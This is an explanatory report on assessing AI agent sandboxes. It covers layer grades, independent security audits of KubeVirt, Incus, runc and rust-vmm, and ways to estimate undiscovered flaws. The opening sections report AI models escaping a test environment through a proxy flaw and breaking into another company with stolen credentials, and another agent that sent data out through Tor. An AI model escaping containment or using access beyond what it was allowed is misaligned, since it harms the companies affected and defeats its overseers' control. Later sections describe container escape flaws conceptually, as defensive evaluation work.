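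Developers can check some grades with ast-probe, a program that runs inside a sandbox and tests each layer without doing damage. Because it runs inside, it can misidentify some virtual machines as an unprotected computer, and it can't detect logs kept on the host. METR warns of a similar mistake with gVisor, which imitates some dangerous-looking kernel controls. Code in the sandbox can write to one of these controls without affecting the host. METR therefore advises testers to judge whether code reached the host, regardless of which controls appear open.

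Outsiders have even less evidence when a company keeps its sandbox private. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from their environment and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The head of Coder tried to grade that environment using only public disclosures.

| Layer | What the disclosures revealed | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | "Highly isolated", with no mechanism named | Unknown |
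| Resource limits | Nothing | Unknown |
| Filesystem | Nothing | Unknown |
| Network | A proxy was the only permitted way out | 2 |
| Credentials | The models used stolen credentials | 0 or 1 |
| Action governance | OpenAI had removed guardrails for the test | 0 or 1 |
| Observability | Logs existed, but nobody quickly connected the two companies' evidence | Partial |

The article gives a definite number only for the network, and two of its estimates are weak. The credentials layer concerns what an agent can see inside its sandbox, so keys that the models stole after leaving it would not affect the grade. The guardrails may have been the model's own refusals, which the taxonomy excludes because they influence what an agent chooses to do. The article concludes that nobody can rate data theft as addressed without the missing details. But its own estimates already make the rating "partial",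 whatever the filesystem grade, because the network reaches 2 and credentials do not.

The network grade also shows that grades give little information about bugs. The models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the proxy. The proxy deserved a 2 both before and after they found the flaw, because the grade reflects a design in which every connection must pass through the proxy. Kernel filters can have flaws too, so a 3 would not have ruled out an escape.

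For the same reason, a high grade doesn't make a sandbox mature. georgebuilds gives nono a 3 on every layer except resource limits, which nono doesn't cover, even though its early releases were unaudited alpha software. The grades reflect the kind of enforcement nono uses, so an audit could find a serious mistake in its code without changing any of them.

None of the seven layers covers recovery after an escape, so a company gets no credit for having a tested way to stop an agent, replace its credentials and undo its changes. TechRadar's contributor also points out that the observability grade does not measure how quickly a warning reaches a person. The grade would therefore not reflect the quick response to the July incident at AISI, when security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff began reviewing the agent's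 activity within minutes.

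## How an independent security review is carried out

Grades like these describe a sandbox's design, so people still need to read and attack its code to find mistakes. In an independent security review, also called an external or third-party audit, qualified people from outside the development team examine a defined version and scope of the software.

A 2025 review of KubeVirt is a useful example because both the reviewers and the project's maintainers wrote about it. Kubernetes runs containers across a cluster of machines, and KubeVirt lets it run virtual machines as well. Two reviewers at the French security company Quarkslab, Kirov and Rolland (2025), described their work in *Kubevirt security audit*. The maintainers gave their account in *Announcing the results of our Security Audit*.

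Two reviews from 2026 were carried out differently in part. Shielder's *Inspektor Gadget Security Audit* covers a tool that records what programs do on Linux machines and Kubernetes clusters. 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* covers Incus, which manages containers and virtual machines. Inspektor Gadget, Incus and KubeVirt are not products for AI agents, but Incus and KubeVirt provide the kind of isolation that an agent sandbox may be built on.

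| Step | What the reviewers start with | What they produce | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing reviewers | A request and a budget | A contract and a named team | The reviewers have reasons to be gentle |
| Setting the scope | The project's code and documentation | An exact version and a list of exclusions | Readers assume the review covered everything |
| Threat model | Talks with the maintainers | Likely attackers, targets and weak points | The two sides disagree about whom to trust |
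| Code reading, automated analysis and fuzzing | Source code | Suspected flaws | Tools miss errors of logic |
| Live testing | A working installation and test accounts | Demonstrated flaws | The test uses access that no attacker would have |
| Severity rating | Demonstrated flaws and the threat model | A ranked list | One rating does not fit every installation |
| Private reporting | The ranked list | Advisories and a deadline | Users hear about only some of the flaws |
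| Repair and retest | The maintainers' changes | Confirmation that each flaw is gone | Nobody outside the project checks the repairs |
| Publication | The results of every earlier step | A public report | Readers see only a short announcement |

### Choosing the reviewers

A project can hire a security company directly, but many open-source projects cannot afford one. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit, arranges reviews for them. Much of its work is for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). According to OSTIF's *CNCF Managed Audit Program Report 2025* (2026), the nonprofit helps define the scope, scores candidate companies, picks a team, tracks the fixes and mediates when the project and the reviewers disagree.

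OSTIF arranged the KubeVirt and Inspektor Gadget reviews. Incus's maintainers asked for theirs, and the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that funds open-source software, paid for it.

Outside funding helps because reviewers can report a lot of embarrassing flaws without annoying the people who pay them. But they still have a reason to keep the project's goodwill, because security companies want more work. Both Shielder and 7ASecurity ended their public announcements with an invitation to hire them. Their praise therefore deserves less weight than their findings. 7ASecurity wrote that Incus had "defended itself well against a broad range of attack vectors" in a report that lists three critical vulnerabilities.

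To judge a review's independence, a reader needs to know who employed the reviewers, who paid them and who could change the report before publication. Quarkslab and 7ASecurity both published their reviewers' names, which also helps because anyone can look up the reviewers' earlier work.

Reviewers can also become less independent by helping with repairs after the review. One member of Quarkslab's team volunteered to help repair KubeVirt, and Shielder's reviewers helped Inspektor Gadget's maintainers design a replacement for a risky permission. This help benefits users, but a reviewer who has helped design a repair is no longer the best person to judge whether it works.

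A project's assessment of itself differs from an independent review. CNCF TAG Security's *KubeVirt Self-Assessment*, written by KubeVirt's developers, carries a notice that it is not an independent audit. Such a document is a good starting point for reviewers, who can check its statements against the code.

### Fixing the version and the scope

Reviewers examine the code as it is at one moment, so they need to record which version they examined. 7ASecurity tested Incus 6.22.0, and an operator can compare that number with the installed version. The German company X41 D-Sec reviewed CRI-O, a program that runs containers for Kubernetes. Its *Source Code Audit on CRI-O Runtime* (2025) identifies the code more precisely, by a single commit, which is one recorded state of the source code.

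In its annual summary, OSTIF gives the scope of Quarkslab's KubeVirt review only as "Main branch". Developers keep changing a main branch, so an operator can't tell from the summary which version of the code Quarkslab reviewed.

The scope of a review can also be narrow. In the same summary, OSTIF lists a review of Notary, a project for signing software, that covered two new cryptographic features. Its review of Istio, which manages traffic between services, covered one component. Either project could truthfully be described as independently reviewed, but a reader who knew only that would overestimate how much the reviewers had examined.

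The review of Inspektor Gadget shows why operators should check what a review excludes. Inspektor Gadget loads small programs into the Linux kernel through a feature called eBPF, and a validator in the kernel checks each program before it runs. OSTIF states that the review excluded this validator and the software that runs WebAssembly, a portable code format. The exclusions are sensible, since other projects maintain both parts and the two reviewers had 35 person-days in total. But Inspektor Gadget still depends on both parts, so an operator has to look elsewhere for evidence about them.

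| Project | Reviewing company | Effort | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| KubeVirt | Quarkslab | 2 reviewers over 37 days | 1 high, 7 medium, 4 low, 3 informational |
| Inspektor Gadget | Shielder | 2 reviewers, 35 person-days | 2 medium, 1 low |
| Incus | 7ASecurity | 8 reviewers, 46 working days | 3 critical, 6 high, 4 medium, 1 low |
| CRI-O | X41 D-Sec | 3 reviewers, 20 person-days | 2 informational |

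These totals are a poor basis for ranking the four projects. Incus was having its first penetration test, which 7ASecurity expected to find more problems than later ones would, while CRI-O was on its second review. The companies also counted findings differently. Quarkslab included three informational entries in its total of 15, while Shielder left six recommendations out of its total of three.

Time limits what any team can find. 7ASecurity's reviewers had 46 days to look for flaws in Incus, write a threat model, and assess how the project builds and publishes its releases. They advised the maintainers to allow a larger budget next time so that testers could look for subtle logic errors and flaws arising from the inner workings of other software Incus uses.

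### Building the threat model

Quarkslab's two reviewers started with KubeVirt's architecture. They worked out who might attack it, how, and through which interfaces, then discussed this threat model with the maintainers. According to CNCF, the reviewers used it to identify likely weak areas, where they concentrated their code reading and automated tests. With 37 days for a large system, they had to choose what to examine, and with a poor threat model they would have chosen the wrong areas.

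Shielder's reviewers hold a session with a project's maintainers before an audit because they have found that they often can't tell from the code alone how people install, configure and use the project. For Inspektor Gadget, the session produced two concerns. The tool needs very high privileges, so an attacker could try to use it to gain control of a machine. Many operators also use it for security monitoring, so an attacker might try to act without leaving a trace.

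To address the second concern, Shielder's reviewers tested whether a program in a container could do things the tool was supposed to record without leaving a record. They found six ways, some of which relied on newer kernel features that the tool did not yet monitor. None of the six lets an attacker take over a machine, so reviewers who had thought only about takeovers might not have looked for them.

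Reviewers and maintainers also have to agree on whom the software trusts. In its review of Inspektor Gadget, Shielder found that remote users could turn on recording for the whole host, which might capture passwords, and first classed this as a vulnerability. The maintainers replied that anyone with this access was already a trusted operator. Shielder accepted the argument but kept the finding in the report as a recommendation, to warn users. That seems the right outcome, because an operator who had planned to give this access to less trusted people now knows not to.

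### Reading and fuzzing the code

Reviewers generally combine their own reading with tools that scan source code for risky patterns. Shielder used the scanners Semgrep and gosec, along with an AI model to help with the review. Scanners cover all the code quickly, but they don't account for what the developers intended. A person can compare the code with the project's specification, as Kirov and Rolland did for KubeVirt. One of their informational findings was that KubeVirt could mount files inside a container in a way its specification did not allow.

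Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to expose faults. 7ASecurity fuzzed the parts of Incus that read backup files and disk images. These are good targets because the files may come from strangers and Incus reads them with high privileges.

One test showed that a damaged backup could make Incus wait forever. Incus identified the type of compression from the first few bytes of the file but did not check how many bytes it had received. It could wrongly treat a very short file as compressed, start a program to unpack it, and wait for data that never came. The maintainers fixed this, and 7ASecurity confirmed the fix.

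Fuzzing also found a crash that the team had already demonstrated on a running server. The maintainers pointed out that the two reports described the same flaw, and 7ASecurity marked the later one as a duplicate. Finding the fault by two methods gives some assurance that it was real, although duplicates make findings harder to count.

A fuzzer mostly detects crashes and hangs, so it tends to miss a program that does the wrong thing without crashing or hanging. Incus, for example, lets an administrator restrict what the users of a project can do. 7ASecurity found that a user could get around those restrictions by importing a backup whose settings violated them, a flaw it rated high severity. Nothing crashed, so a tester had to know the restrictions to see that Incus had failed to apply them.

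### Testing a running system

A suspected flaw may be harmless in running software because another check stops the attack, so reviewers try to reproduce their findings on a real installation. Shielder's reviewers built three installations, which CNCF describes as a single Linux machine, a service controlled from another computer and a small Kubernetes cluster. Incus's maintainers gave 7ASecurity a test server, user accounts and the source code. A successful test produces steps that the maintainers can repeat, which reduces disputes about the finding.

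Testers can still draw the wrong conclusion if they use privileges that an attacker would not have. 7ASecurity showed that Incus would display a protected host file if someone placed a link to it in the log folder. But the maintainers explained that only the host's administrator can write to that folder, and the administrator can already read every file. 7ASecurity kept the finding in its report as informational and included the maintainers' explanation.

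### Rating severity

Reviewers rate a flaw by the damage it could do and by what an attacker would need to exploit it. For KubeVirt, both depend on how the system divides its work. Each virtual machine runs inside its own pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes manages, and the pod has few privileges. A component called virt-handler, which has many more privileges, runs on every host and prepares files and devices for the pods.

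Quarkslab's only high-severity finding was in a KubeVirt feature that lets a virtual machine use a file on the host as its disk. KubeVirt was supposed to allow only files owned by one low-privilege account, but a logic error in the option to create a missing file broke this limit. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-64324*, a person with permission to create virtual machines could use the error to read and change files owned by more privileged accounts on the host. Those files might include credentials.

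That counts as an escape, even though it didn't require breaking the virtual machine's own isolation. KubeVirt exposed a file that it should have blocked access to. The folder-sharing option in the MXC preview had a similar weakness.

KubeVirt's developers fixed the vulnerability by removing the code that changed the owner and permissions of these disk files. KubeVirt had used that code to make up for storage systems that don't support a Kubernetes ownership setting. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-64324 (GCVE-0-2025-64324)* (2025), a record in a public vulnerability database, lists versions 1.6.1 and 1.7.0 as fixed.

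Experts still disagreed about how serious the flaw was. They used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which turns the answers to a fixed set of questions into a score from 0 to 10. The flaw scored 7.7 in the US National Vulnerability Database and 6.0 from Red Hat, which sells a product based on KubeVirt. The scores differed only because the database entry listed the privileges an attacker needs beforehand as "none", while Red Hat listed them as "high".

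The "None" rating is hard to defend, since an attacker must be able to create virtual machines. But in its answer, Red Hat assumes that only trusted users have that permission. If a company lets an AI agent create virtual machines with host disks, the flaw is about as serious as the higher score indicates, and the agent's developer should treat it that way.

The surrounding isolation lowered the severity of most of the other findings. In one medium-severity case, virt-handler did not check whether a file in a pod was a link to somewhere else, so an attacker could use a link to make virt-handler change the ownership of any file on the host. But according to GCVE (2025), another public vulnerability database, the attacker must already control the pod's file system. To gain that control, code inside the virtual machine would normally have to break out of the machine first.

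By contrast, another medium-severity flaw could be exploited directly from a virtual machine with a specially prepared disk, but CIRCL's *ghsa-qw6q-3pgr-5cwq* (2025) describes access only to files in the machine's own pod. That pod has few privileges and serves only that machine, so the attacker gained much less than access to the host.

Kirov and Rolland concluded that to exploit most of their findings, an attacker would already need some form of access, such as control of a host or access to one of KubeVirt's components. The maintainers attributed this to their earlier work to run pods without special privileges by default.

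The argument is sound as long as the condition is hard to meet, which depends on the installation. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7374* describes a later flaw in which virt-handler again failed to check links properly. A user with editing rights in one part of a cluster could exploit it and possibly take control of the whole cluster. Red Hat's suggested workaround was to stop users from running commands inside the pods of virtual machines. Evidently some ordinary users could run commands there without first breaking out of a virtual machine.

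An operator who reads "medium" in a report should check the condition the rating depends on. Reviewers rate flaws one at a time, so two medium flaws may be worse together if the first gives an attacker what the second requires.

### Reporting the flaws privately

Reviewers usually tell the maintainers about flaws before publishing them. Shielder's reviewers used GitHub's private reporting page. Quarkslab gave its findings privately to KubeVirt's maintainers, who had an agreed period to respond before publication. A publication deadline prevents maintainers from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely.

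Sometimes other projects need the warning as well. Incus began as a copy of LXD, and the two still share code. In the forum thread *Possible vulnerabilities*, a user asked whether a series of LXD advisories also applied to Incus. The reply was that most had come from Incus, where several researchers and security companies had been looking for flaws for months, and that the two projects share such information.

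Maintainers and reviewers then decide which flaws get a CVE. In *KubeVirt Security Audit*, Burden (2025) told the project's developers that seven flaws had received CVEs, one rated high and six medium. The one medium finding without a CVE concerned where Kubernetes places a privileged component. None of the low or informational findings received a CVE.

CNCF's announcement of the review named only one of the seven CVEs, the one for the high-severity flaw. An operator who relied on the announcement would have missed the other six, including one for a flaw that could change the ownership of host files. Kirov and Rolland's own table lists all seven.

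### Repair and retest

After the maintainers change the code, someone should repeat the original test, as 7ASecurity did for Incus. Almost every entry in its report has a note on whether the maintainers resolved the problem and whether 7ASecurity confirmed the fix, usually with a link to the change. By 7ASecurity's count, the maintainers resolved all 14 vulnerabilities and 14 of the 17 recommendations, and 7ASecurity confirmed each fix.

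The other three recommendations, including the log-file entry, record disagreements or explanations. In another of the three, the maintainers declined to write a single guide to secure settings because people use Incus so differently. They said they were addressing the problem through related products.

The third is harder to settle. 7ASecurity warned that a logged-in user could exhaust the server by opening a very large number of command sessions. The maintainers replied that Incus cancels a session if nobody connects to it within ten seconds. That answers only part of the concern, because 7ASecurity's demonstration connected to the sessions and kept them open. The maintainers also said operators can watch for unusual numbers of sessions, which would help them notice an attack but wouldn't prevent one. An operator who gives accounts to strangers, or to agents, may reasonably agree with the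 reviewers.

Publishing the objections was more useful than dropping the entries or leaving them unexplained, because readers can see both arguments and decide which fits their own installation. 7ASecurity also reclassified one finding as an improvement rather than a vulnerability and marked two as duplicates, so the report's 31 entries describe 29 separate issues.

In their public announcements about KubeVirt, the reviewers and maintainers described help with the repairs but did not mention a retest. OSTIF reports that maintainers fixed 97% of the 112 findings from its 2025 reviews for CNCF, including every one of medium severity or above. That record is impressive, but a reader should still check whether an outsider confirmed each project's repairs.

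A fix may also make an attack detectable without preventing it. Shielder found that a container could hide later activity by flooding Inspektor Gadget with harmless events until the tool silently dropped new ones. The maintainers made the tool keep track of lost events. An attacker can still cause events to be lost, but operators can now set an alarm for when this happens.

Sources can disagree even about which version fixes a flaw. Another flaw in Inspektor Gadget let attackers who controlled some of the build settings run commands on a machine that was building one of its tracing programs. Shielder wrote that version 0.51.1 fixed it, while CNCF said 0.48.1 did and told users that 0.50.1 contained the fixes for all three vulnerabilities. If Shielder is right, a user on 0.50.1 is still exposed. Installing the newest release avoids the problem, but a company that has to stay on an older version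 would need to check the code.

### Publishing the report

Quarkslab reviewed KubeVirt early in 2025, and Kirov and Rolland published their account on November 7. Fixing the flaws presumably took much of the time in between. The public CVE record for the most serious finding, a high-severity flaw, appeared on November 18, so a company that relied only on CVE records learned of it 11 days after the account was published.

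The release notes did not give a clear warning either. KubeVirt's entry for the fix described a change in how the software handles file ownership and did not mention a vulnerability. Maintainers have a good reason to write this way before a flaw is made public, since a franker note would point attackers to it.

Announcements of security reviews are usually much shorter than the full reports and tend to be more favorable. CNCF's article on Inspektor Gadget quoted Shielder's judgment that the project's security was "adequately mature". The article also explained the vulnerabilities and the remaining work, which makes it better than most summaries, but an operator still needs the full report to see how the reviewers tested each part.

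Summaries can also count findings differently from the full report. X41 D-Sec's report on CRI-O lists no security issues and two informational notes. CNCF's *CRI-O completes second OSTIF audit* (2026) lists the same result as two informational findings. Neither is wrong, but someone comparing projects by their number of findings would get zero from the report and two from the summary.

The article on CRI-O lists what the reviewers examined, including how the software implements its sandbox, how it checks container images and how well its developers use fuzzing. Such a list makes a result with no vulnerabilities much more informative, because readers can see where the reviewers looked.

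### Reviews of products made for AI agents

All four reviews cover general infrastructure. Published outside reviews of sandboxes made for AI agents are much harder to find, and a developer may well find none. A company may have commissioned a review and kept the report private, but a customer who can't read it has little way to judge its scope or results.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* reports on attacks against large proprietary agent systems. The testers found that vulnerabilities persisted even though the developers had adopted stricter standards, and that many were of types long familiar from older software. This suggests that ordinary review methods would also work on agent products. But the abstract does not name the products or state whether the testers were independent of the developers, so a customer can't use the results to judge any particular sandbox.

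The maker of an agent sandbox may instead cite a review of the isolation layer under its product. A company that built its sandbox on KubeVirt could fairly cite Quarkslab's review of KubeVirt as evidence about how KubeVirt separates virtual machines from the host. But that review did not cover the company's network proxy, its handling of credentials or the code that turns a customer's policy into KubeVirt settings.

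## What a review report does and does not show

Customers have to compare the reviewed version, scope and configuration with what they will run to judge how far a review report applies to the product they are buying. They also need to know what the reviewers left out, how much time the reviewers had, and which problems remain unfixed.

### A report with no vulnerabilities

In September 2023, two reviewers at X41 D-Sec examined rust-vmm, a set of packages for building virtual machine monitors. Firecracker uses some of these packages. In *Code Review of the Rust VMM Project*, Moesl-Canaval and Femmer (2023) reported no issues with a direct effect on security and called the code highly robust. They added six informational notes, several about missing checks that could cause problems if programmers later used the code differently. A developer choosing a microVM for an agent might take this as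 a clean result for Firecracker.

The reviewers read only eleven rust-vmm packages, which didn't include Firecracker's own code or its jailer. They also didn't review KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that handles requests from one of those packages. An escape from a Firecracker microVM can go through either the monitor or KVM, so the review covered only part of the monitor and none of KVM.

Moesl-Canaval and Femmer themselves wrote that the hypervisor, which for Firecracker is KVM, provides many of the security guarantees, and suggested that users also consider auditing it. For a Firecracker user, that suggestion may be the most important sentence in the report, though it is easy to miss in a summary full of praise.

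The reviewers had 30 person-days, or fewer than three for each package. They considered this enough for reasonable coverage, but they worked from the source code and did not attack a running system. They praised the fuzzing in one package and advised the maintainers to consider it for the others.

A later flaw, described in one of the six notes, gives some idea of what such a review can miss. A module that handles data of varying length could write outside its own memory if given an extremely large length, although programs using the package couldn't call the faulty function directly. The maintainers fixed the flaw within a week.

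On January 2, 2024, eight weeks after the date on the public report, another memory flaw in the same module received a CVE identifier. Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-50711* (2024) rates it medium and attributes it to a missing check on the length of the data. It affected every version from 0.5.0 until the fix in 0.12.0, so the code X41 examined very probably contained it. Two specialists had found one length error in the module and apparently missed another. This is an ordinary outcome for a review of this size, and they had warned that no audit can guarantee that no bugs remain.

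### Whether the reviewed configuration is the one in use

Even a report on the right version may describe a system that is set up differently from the customer's. In 2025, the security company NCC Group assessed Confidential Space, a Google cloud service that isolates sensitive workloads. Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025), in *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, identified the versions of the main program, the operating system and the kernel, and disclosed that Google had turned on some pre-production features for the test. A customer without those features would be running a slightly different system from the one they tested.

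The reviewers found no major vulnerabilities, but their threat model included a customer mistake that no existing control would prevent. If a customer wrote an overly broad access policy for data stored in Amazon's cloud, the workload could run on a debugging version of the system. An attacker might then steal the token that gives access to the data. The favorable result therefore assumes that customers write this policy correctly.

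An agent sandbox built on the container program runc raises a similar problem. The German security company Cure53 reviewed runc in late 2019, and its *Security-Review Report runc 11.-12.2019* (Heiderich, Wege and colleagues, 2019) warned that some files visible inside a container control the host's kernel. Docker configures runc to make those files read-only, but runc's documentation did not explain the danger. A new sandbox with its own settings could leave out this protection and still truthfully advertise that it used the software Cure53 had reviewed.

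### runc's favorable verdict and the three escapes

Cure53's report concluded that runc was "mature and safe". On November 5, 2025, the runc maintainer Aleksa Sarai publicly disclosed three flaws that could each let code in a container take over the host. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, scored the severity of each flaw at 7.3 out of 10 for runc alone and expected a much higher score for systems such as Docker or Kubernetes.

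All three flaws were already in the code when Cure53 reviewed runc 1.0.0-rc9 in 2019. Two of them affected every known version of runc, and the third affected every version from 1.0.0-rc3 onward.

The review was small. Seven people spent a total of 18 person-days on it, including time on documentation, tests and how the project handled reports of flaws. The code reading took only a few days. Heiderich and colleagues described it as brief and said it was meant to help decide whether runc needed a more thorough audit.

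An outsider, Leopold Schabel, discovered the only vulnerability in their report while the review was under way. They were wrong to treat the low count as evidence that the audit had been thorough and the code was good, because a superficial audit of bad code could also produce a low count.

The runc reviewers' technical warning was much better than their verdict. They wrote that runc's approach of identifying files by their paths was generally not safe against race conditions, in which another program changes where a path leads after runc has checked it but before runc uses it. They recommended replacing paths with file descriptors, which keep referring to the same file even if someone changes the path.

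All three 2025 flaws let an attacker redirect runc to the wrong file. *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* (2025), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes one of them as mainly a more sophisticated version of the flaw in the 2019 report.

By January 2020, the maintainers had responded to the warning with a temporary fix, as Perrin (2020) explained in *Open Sourcing runc Security Audit* on behalf of the Open Container Initiative, runc's parent organization. Attackers could still get around the fix in certain configurations, and Sarai was still working on a deeper redesign. The maintainers later discussed the remaining attack at conferences as future work, but they still hadn't finished the redesign when researchers reported the flaw. The 2025 repair took more than 20 patches.

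A developer who read only the verdict in 2020 would have trusted runc too much. Following the finding to Perrin's announcement would have shown that the fix was partial and that the danger depended on who could choose a container's mounts (the files and folders attached to it). The 2025 attacks also depended on custom mounts. Sarai warned that the files used to build container images can specify such mounts, so an agent allowed to build images could be exposed even if it can't start containers any other way.

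The review identified the underlying weakness six years before the 2025 disclosures, so the disclosures don't show that it was worthless. They also don't show that a longer review would have found all three flaws, although reviewers with more time would have had good reason to concentrate on this part of the code. Switching to another container runtime might not have helped, since Sarai reported that crun and youki appeared to have similar flaws.

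### Estimating what the reviewers missed

If two reviewers examine the same code independently, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark and release the animals they catch, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the simplest version, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, and notes that researchers have used capture-recapture to estimate the number of faults in large codebases.

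Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 4 of the first reviewer's 12, or one third. If the second reviewer finds a third of all flaws, then the 10 on that list are a third of the total, which must be 30:

estimated total = (first list × second list) / shared flaws = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, so about 12 remain.

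Chance has a large effect on an estimate from such small counts. With 3 shared flaws the estimate would be 40, and with 5 it would be 24. In *The Undiscovered* (2015), the security researcher Dan Geer recommends correcting the estimate by adding one to each of the three counts and subtracting one from the result. That gives 13 × 11 / 5 − 1 = 27.6, which leaves about 10 flaws undiscovered.

The method assumes that the reviewers work independently on the same version, that every flaw is equally likely to be found, and that someone can tell when two findings describe the same flaw. The maintainers also have to leave the flaws the first reviewer finds in place until the second has finished, which is hard to justify in software that people are using. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes this procedure and warns that the estimate may have little value if developers change the code quickly,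 because new code brings new flaws.

Geer describes another method that suits repaired flaws better, because it removes the flaws found in the first review before the second begins. Suppose a first review finds 12 flaws, the maintainers fix them all, and a second review with the same effort finds 8. Removing 12 flaws reduced the number found by 4, so each review finds about a third of the flaws present. There were therefore about 36 flaws originally, and about 16 are still undiscovered. This assumes that the repairs introduced no new flaws and that the remaining flaws are no harder to find than the first 12.

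In practice, some flaws are hard for every reviewer to find, which makes the overlap estimate too low. For example, software might have 20 easy flaws and 40 hard ones, and each reviewer might have a 1 in 2 chance of finding each easy flaw and a 1 in 20 chance of finding each hard one. On average, each reviewer finds 10 easy flaws and 2 hard ones, and two reviewers share about 5, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is 12 × 12 / 5, or about 29 flaws, but the software has 60. The overlap on easy flaws makes the search look more complete than it was.

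Two reviewers who use the same scanner or have the same training also tend to share findings, which makes the estimate too low. If they divide the code between them, they will share few findings and the estimate will be too high.

Readers can seldom do this calculation themselves. Moesl-Canaval and Femmer wrote that more than one auditor independently reviewed the same parts of rust-vmm, but their report combines the results. Separate lists wouldn't have helped much here, because neither would have contained any vulnerabilities. The simple formula would then divide zero by zero and Geer's corrected version would give an estimate of zero, so neither would have indicated the memory flaw disclosed in January.

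Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, questions whether there is a manageable total of undiscovered vulnerabilities to estimate. The argument uses Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing that implies no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioral property. Spring concludes that undiscovered vulnerabilities are essentially unlimited in practice and recommends prioritizing quick patching and resilient design.

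Spring's caution is useful even though the theorem doesn't prove that every program has endless flaws. An estimate of 30 covers only the kinds of flaws these reviewers could find, and an attacker may have different skills and much more time.

### Evidence that resembles a review

Open code lets outsiders review a sandbox, but it doesn't show that a qualified person has done so. A customer still needs to find that out, even when the sandbox's maker points out that anyone can audit the code. runc's code was open and widely used, yet it contained all three escapes from at least 2019 until 2025.

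A **self-review** can be valuable because the maintainers know the code best. After learning of the 2025 flaws, runc's maintainers checked every file write in runc. But the two public accounts of this check are hard to reconcile. OSV describes several places where an attacker might be able to misuse these writes, while Sarai reports that the check found no further problematic ones. They may be counting the same places differently. A formal report with a defined scope would have made this clear.

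The maker also chooses the tests and the headline. Edera sells a system that runs each workload in its own small virtual machine, called a zone. Its *Container Escape Benchmark* reports "zero escapes" from these zones. In the detailed results, Edera's system blocked 16 of 18 attack scenarios and mitigated one. The remaining scenario exposed the host through a folder that the configuration had shared with the zone. Edera explains that all 18 would be blocked or mitigated without such folders, so the headline is accurate only for customers who don't use them.

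Edera has stronger outside evidence, although it provides the full report only on request. The security company Trail of Bits examined Edera's system for four weeks in September and October 2025, with full access to the source code. According to Edera's *Security Built Into Our DNA*, the reviewers found no high- or medium-severity flaws and nothing that would compromise the isolation of zones from one another or from the host.

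That is a good result on the question that matters most for a sandbox. But Edera's announcement omits the exact version reviewed, the exclusions and the reasons for the severity ratings. Trail of Bits' *Edera Runtime Container* (2025) adds the titles of all 15 findings, 10 rated low severity and 5 informational. One of the low-severity findings is that a component could mount to folders outside its intended container. The rating may be low because the surrounding zone would limit the damage, but the title alone isn't enough to confirm that.

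Trail of Bits also lists the Edera report as a PDF in its catalog, so customers should check the reviewer's website before asking the vendor for a copy. They should ask which release contains the fixes, because Edera was still working on the findings when it announced the result.

**Certificates** such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are relevant when a vendor will store a customer's data, but a vendor can have both even if no outsider has ever tried to escape from its sandbox. SOC 2 is strictly a report rather than a certificate, though companies advertise it in much the same way. It gives an accounting firm's opinion on a service company's controls, such as how the company grants employees access to customer data. ISO 27001 is a standard for how an organization manages information security.

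**Company-wide AI audits** are broader still. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that they agreed to set up internal controls over their most advanced models and to have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work. The controls should keep models from hacking or accessing other systems in unintended ways, so an auditor might well look at how a company contains its models.

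CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the signers as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The milestones announced so far don't include a public report on any particular sandbox. The agreement doesn't cover Microsoft, which makes MXC and is not among the signers. A customer of Anthropic or OpenAI may eventually learn something useful from these audits about how the company supervises its models, but would still need separate evidence about the version of Claude Code or Codex on a developer's laptop.

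### Reviews as marketing

Skeptics object that companies buy reviews mainly to advertise them, and that each review describes software that has changed by the time customers install it. Edera's announcement gives them some support. In it, Edera says it passed its first test "with flying colors" and tells customers they can safely run outdated software. The reviewers mostly asked about isolation. An attacker who exploits an old program inside a zone could still take any data and credentials the zone holds, however well the zone protects the host.

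Trail of Bits publishes the reports that its clients clear for release, and clients have a reason to hold back embarrassing ones. The published reports therefore probably give too favorable a picture of the software that companies submit for review.

A company's motive for buying a review doesn't determine what the reviewers find. CNCF publicized the KubeVirt review even though the reviewers had found a high-severity flaw. KubeVirt's users benefited from the repairs whatever the reason for the review.

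Even a recent review can miss flaws in the code it covers. The version of runc that Cure53 examined already contained the three escapes, and the flaw later found in rust-vmm was very probably present when that code was reviewed. A more recent date on either report would therefore not have made it more reliable.

A review report's age matters more for a sandbox that changes as quickly as MXC. Moesl-Canaval and Femmer recommended regular audits even for rust-vmm, because a change in one part of the software can unintentionally weaken another. Maintainers can ask reviewers to examine only what has changed since an earlier version instead of paying for a complete review each time. Trail of Bits lists one such "diff review", of blockchain software, for May 2026.

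## Attack surface, vulnerability history, patching, fuzzing and proofs

Customers who can't find a useful review of a sandbox can still examine its public record. Andronchik and Lokhmakov did this for five products in May 2026 and also ran tests inside them. Such comparisons are rare. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark.

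Three of the five products run code in microVMs. arrakis uses the virtual machine monitor Cloud Hypervisor, e2b uses Firecracker, and microsandbox uses libkrun. The fourth is gVisor itself, and the fifth, daytona, runs code in ordinary containers that runc starts.

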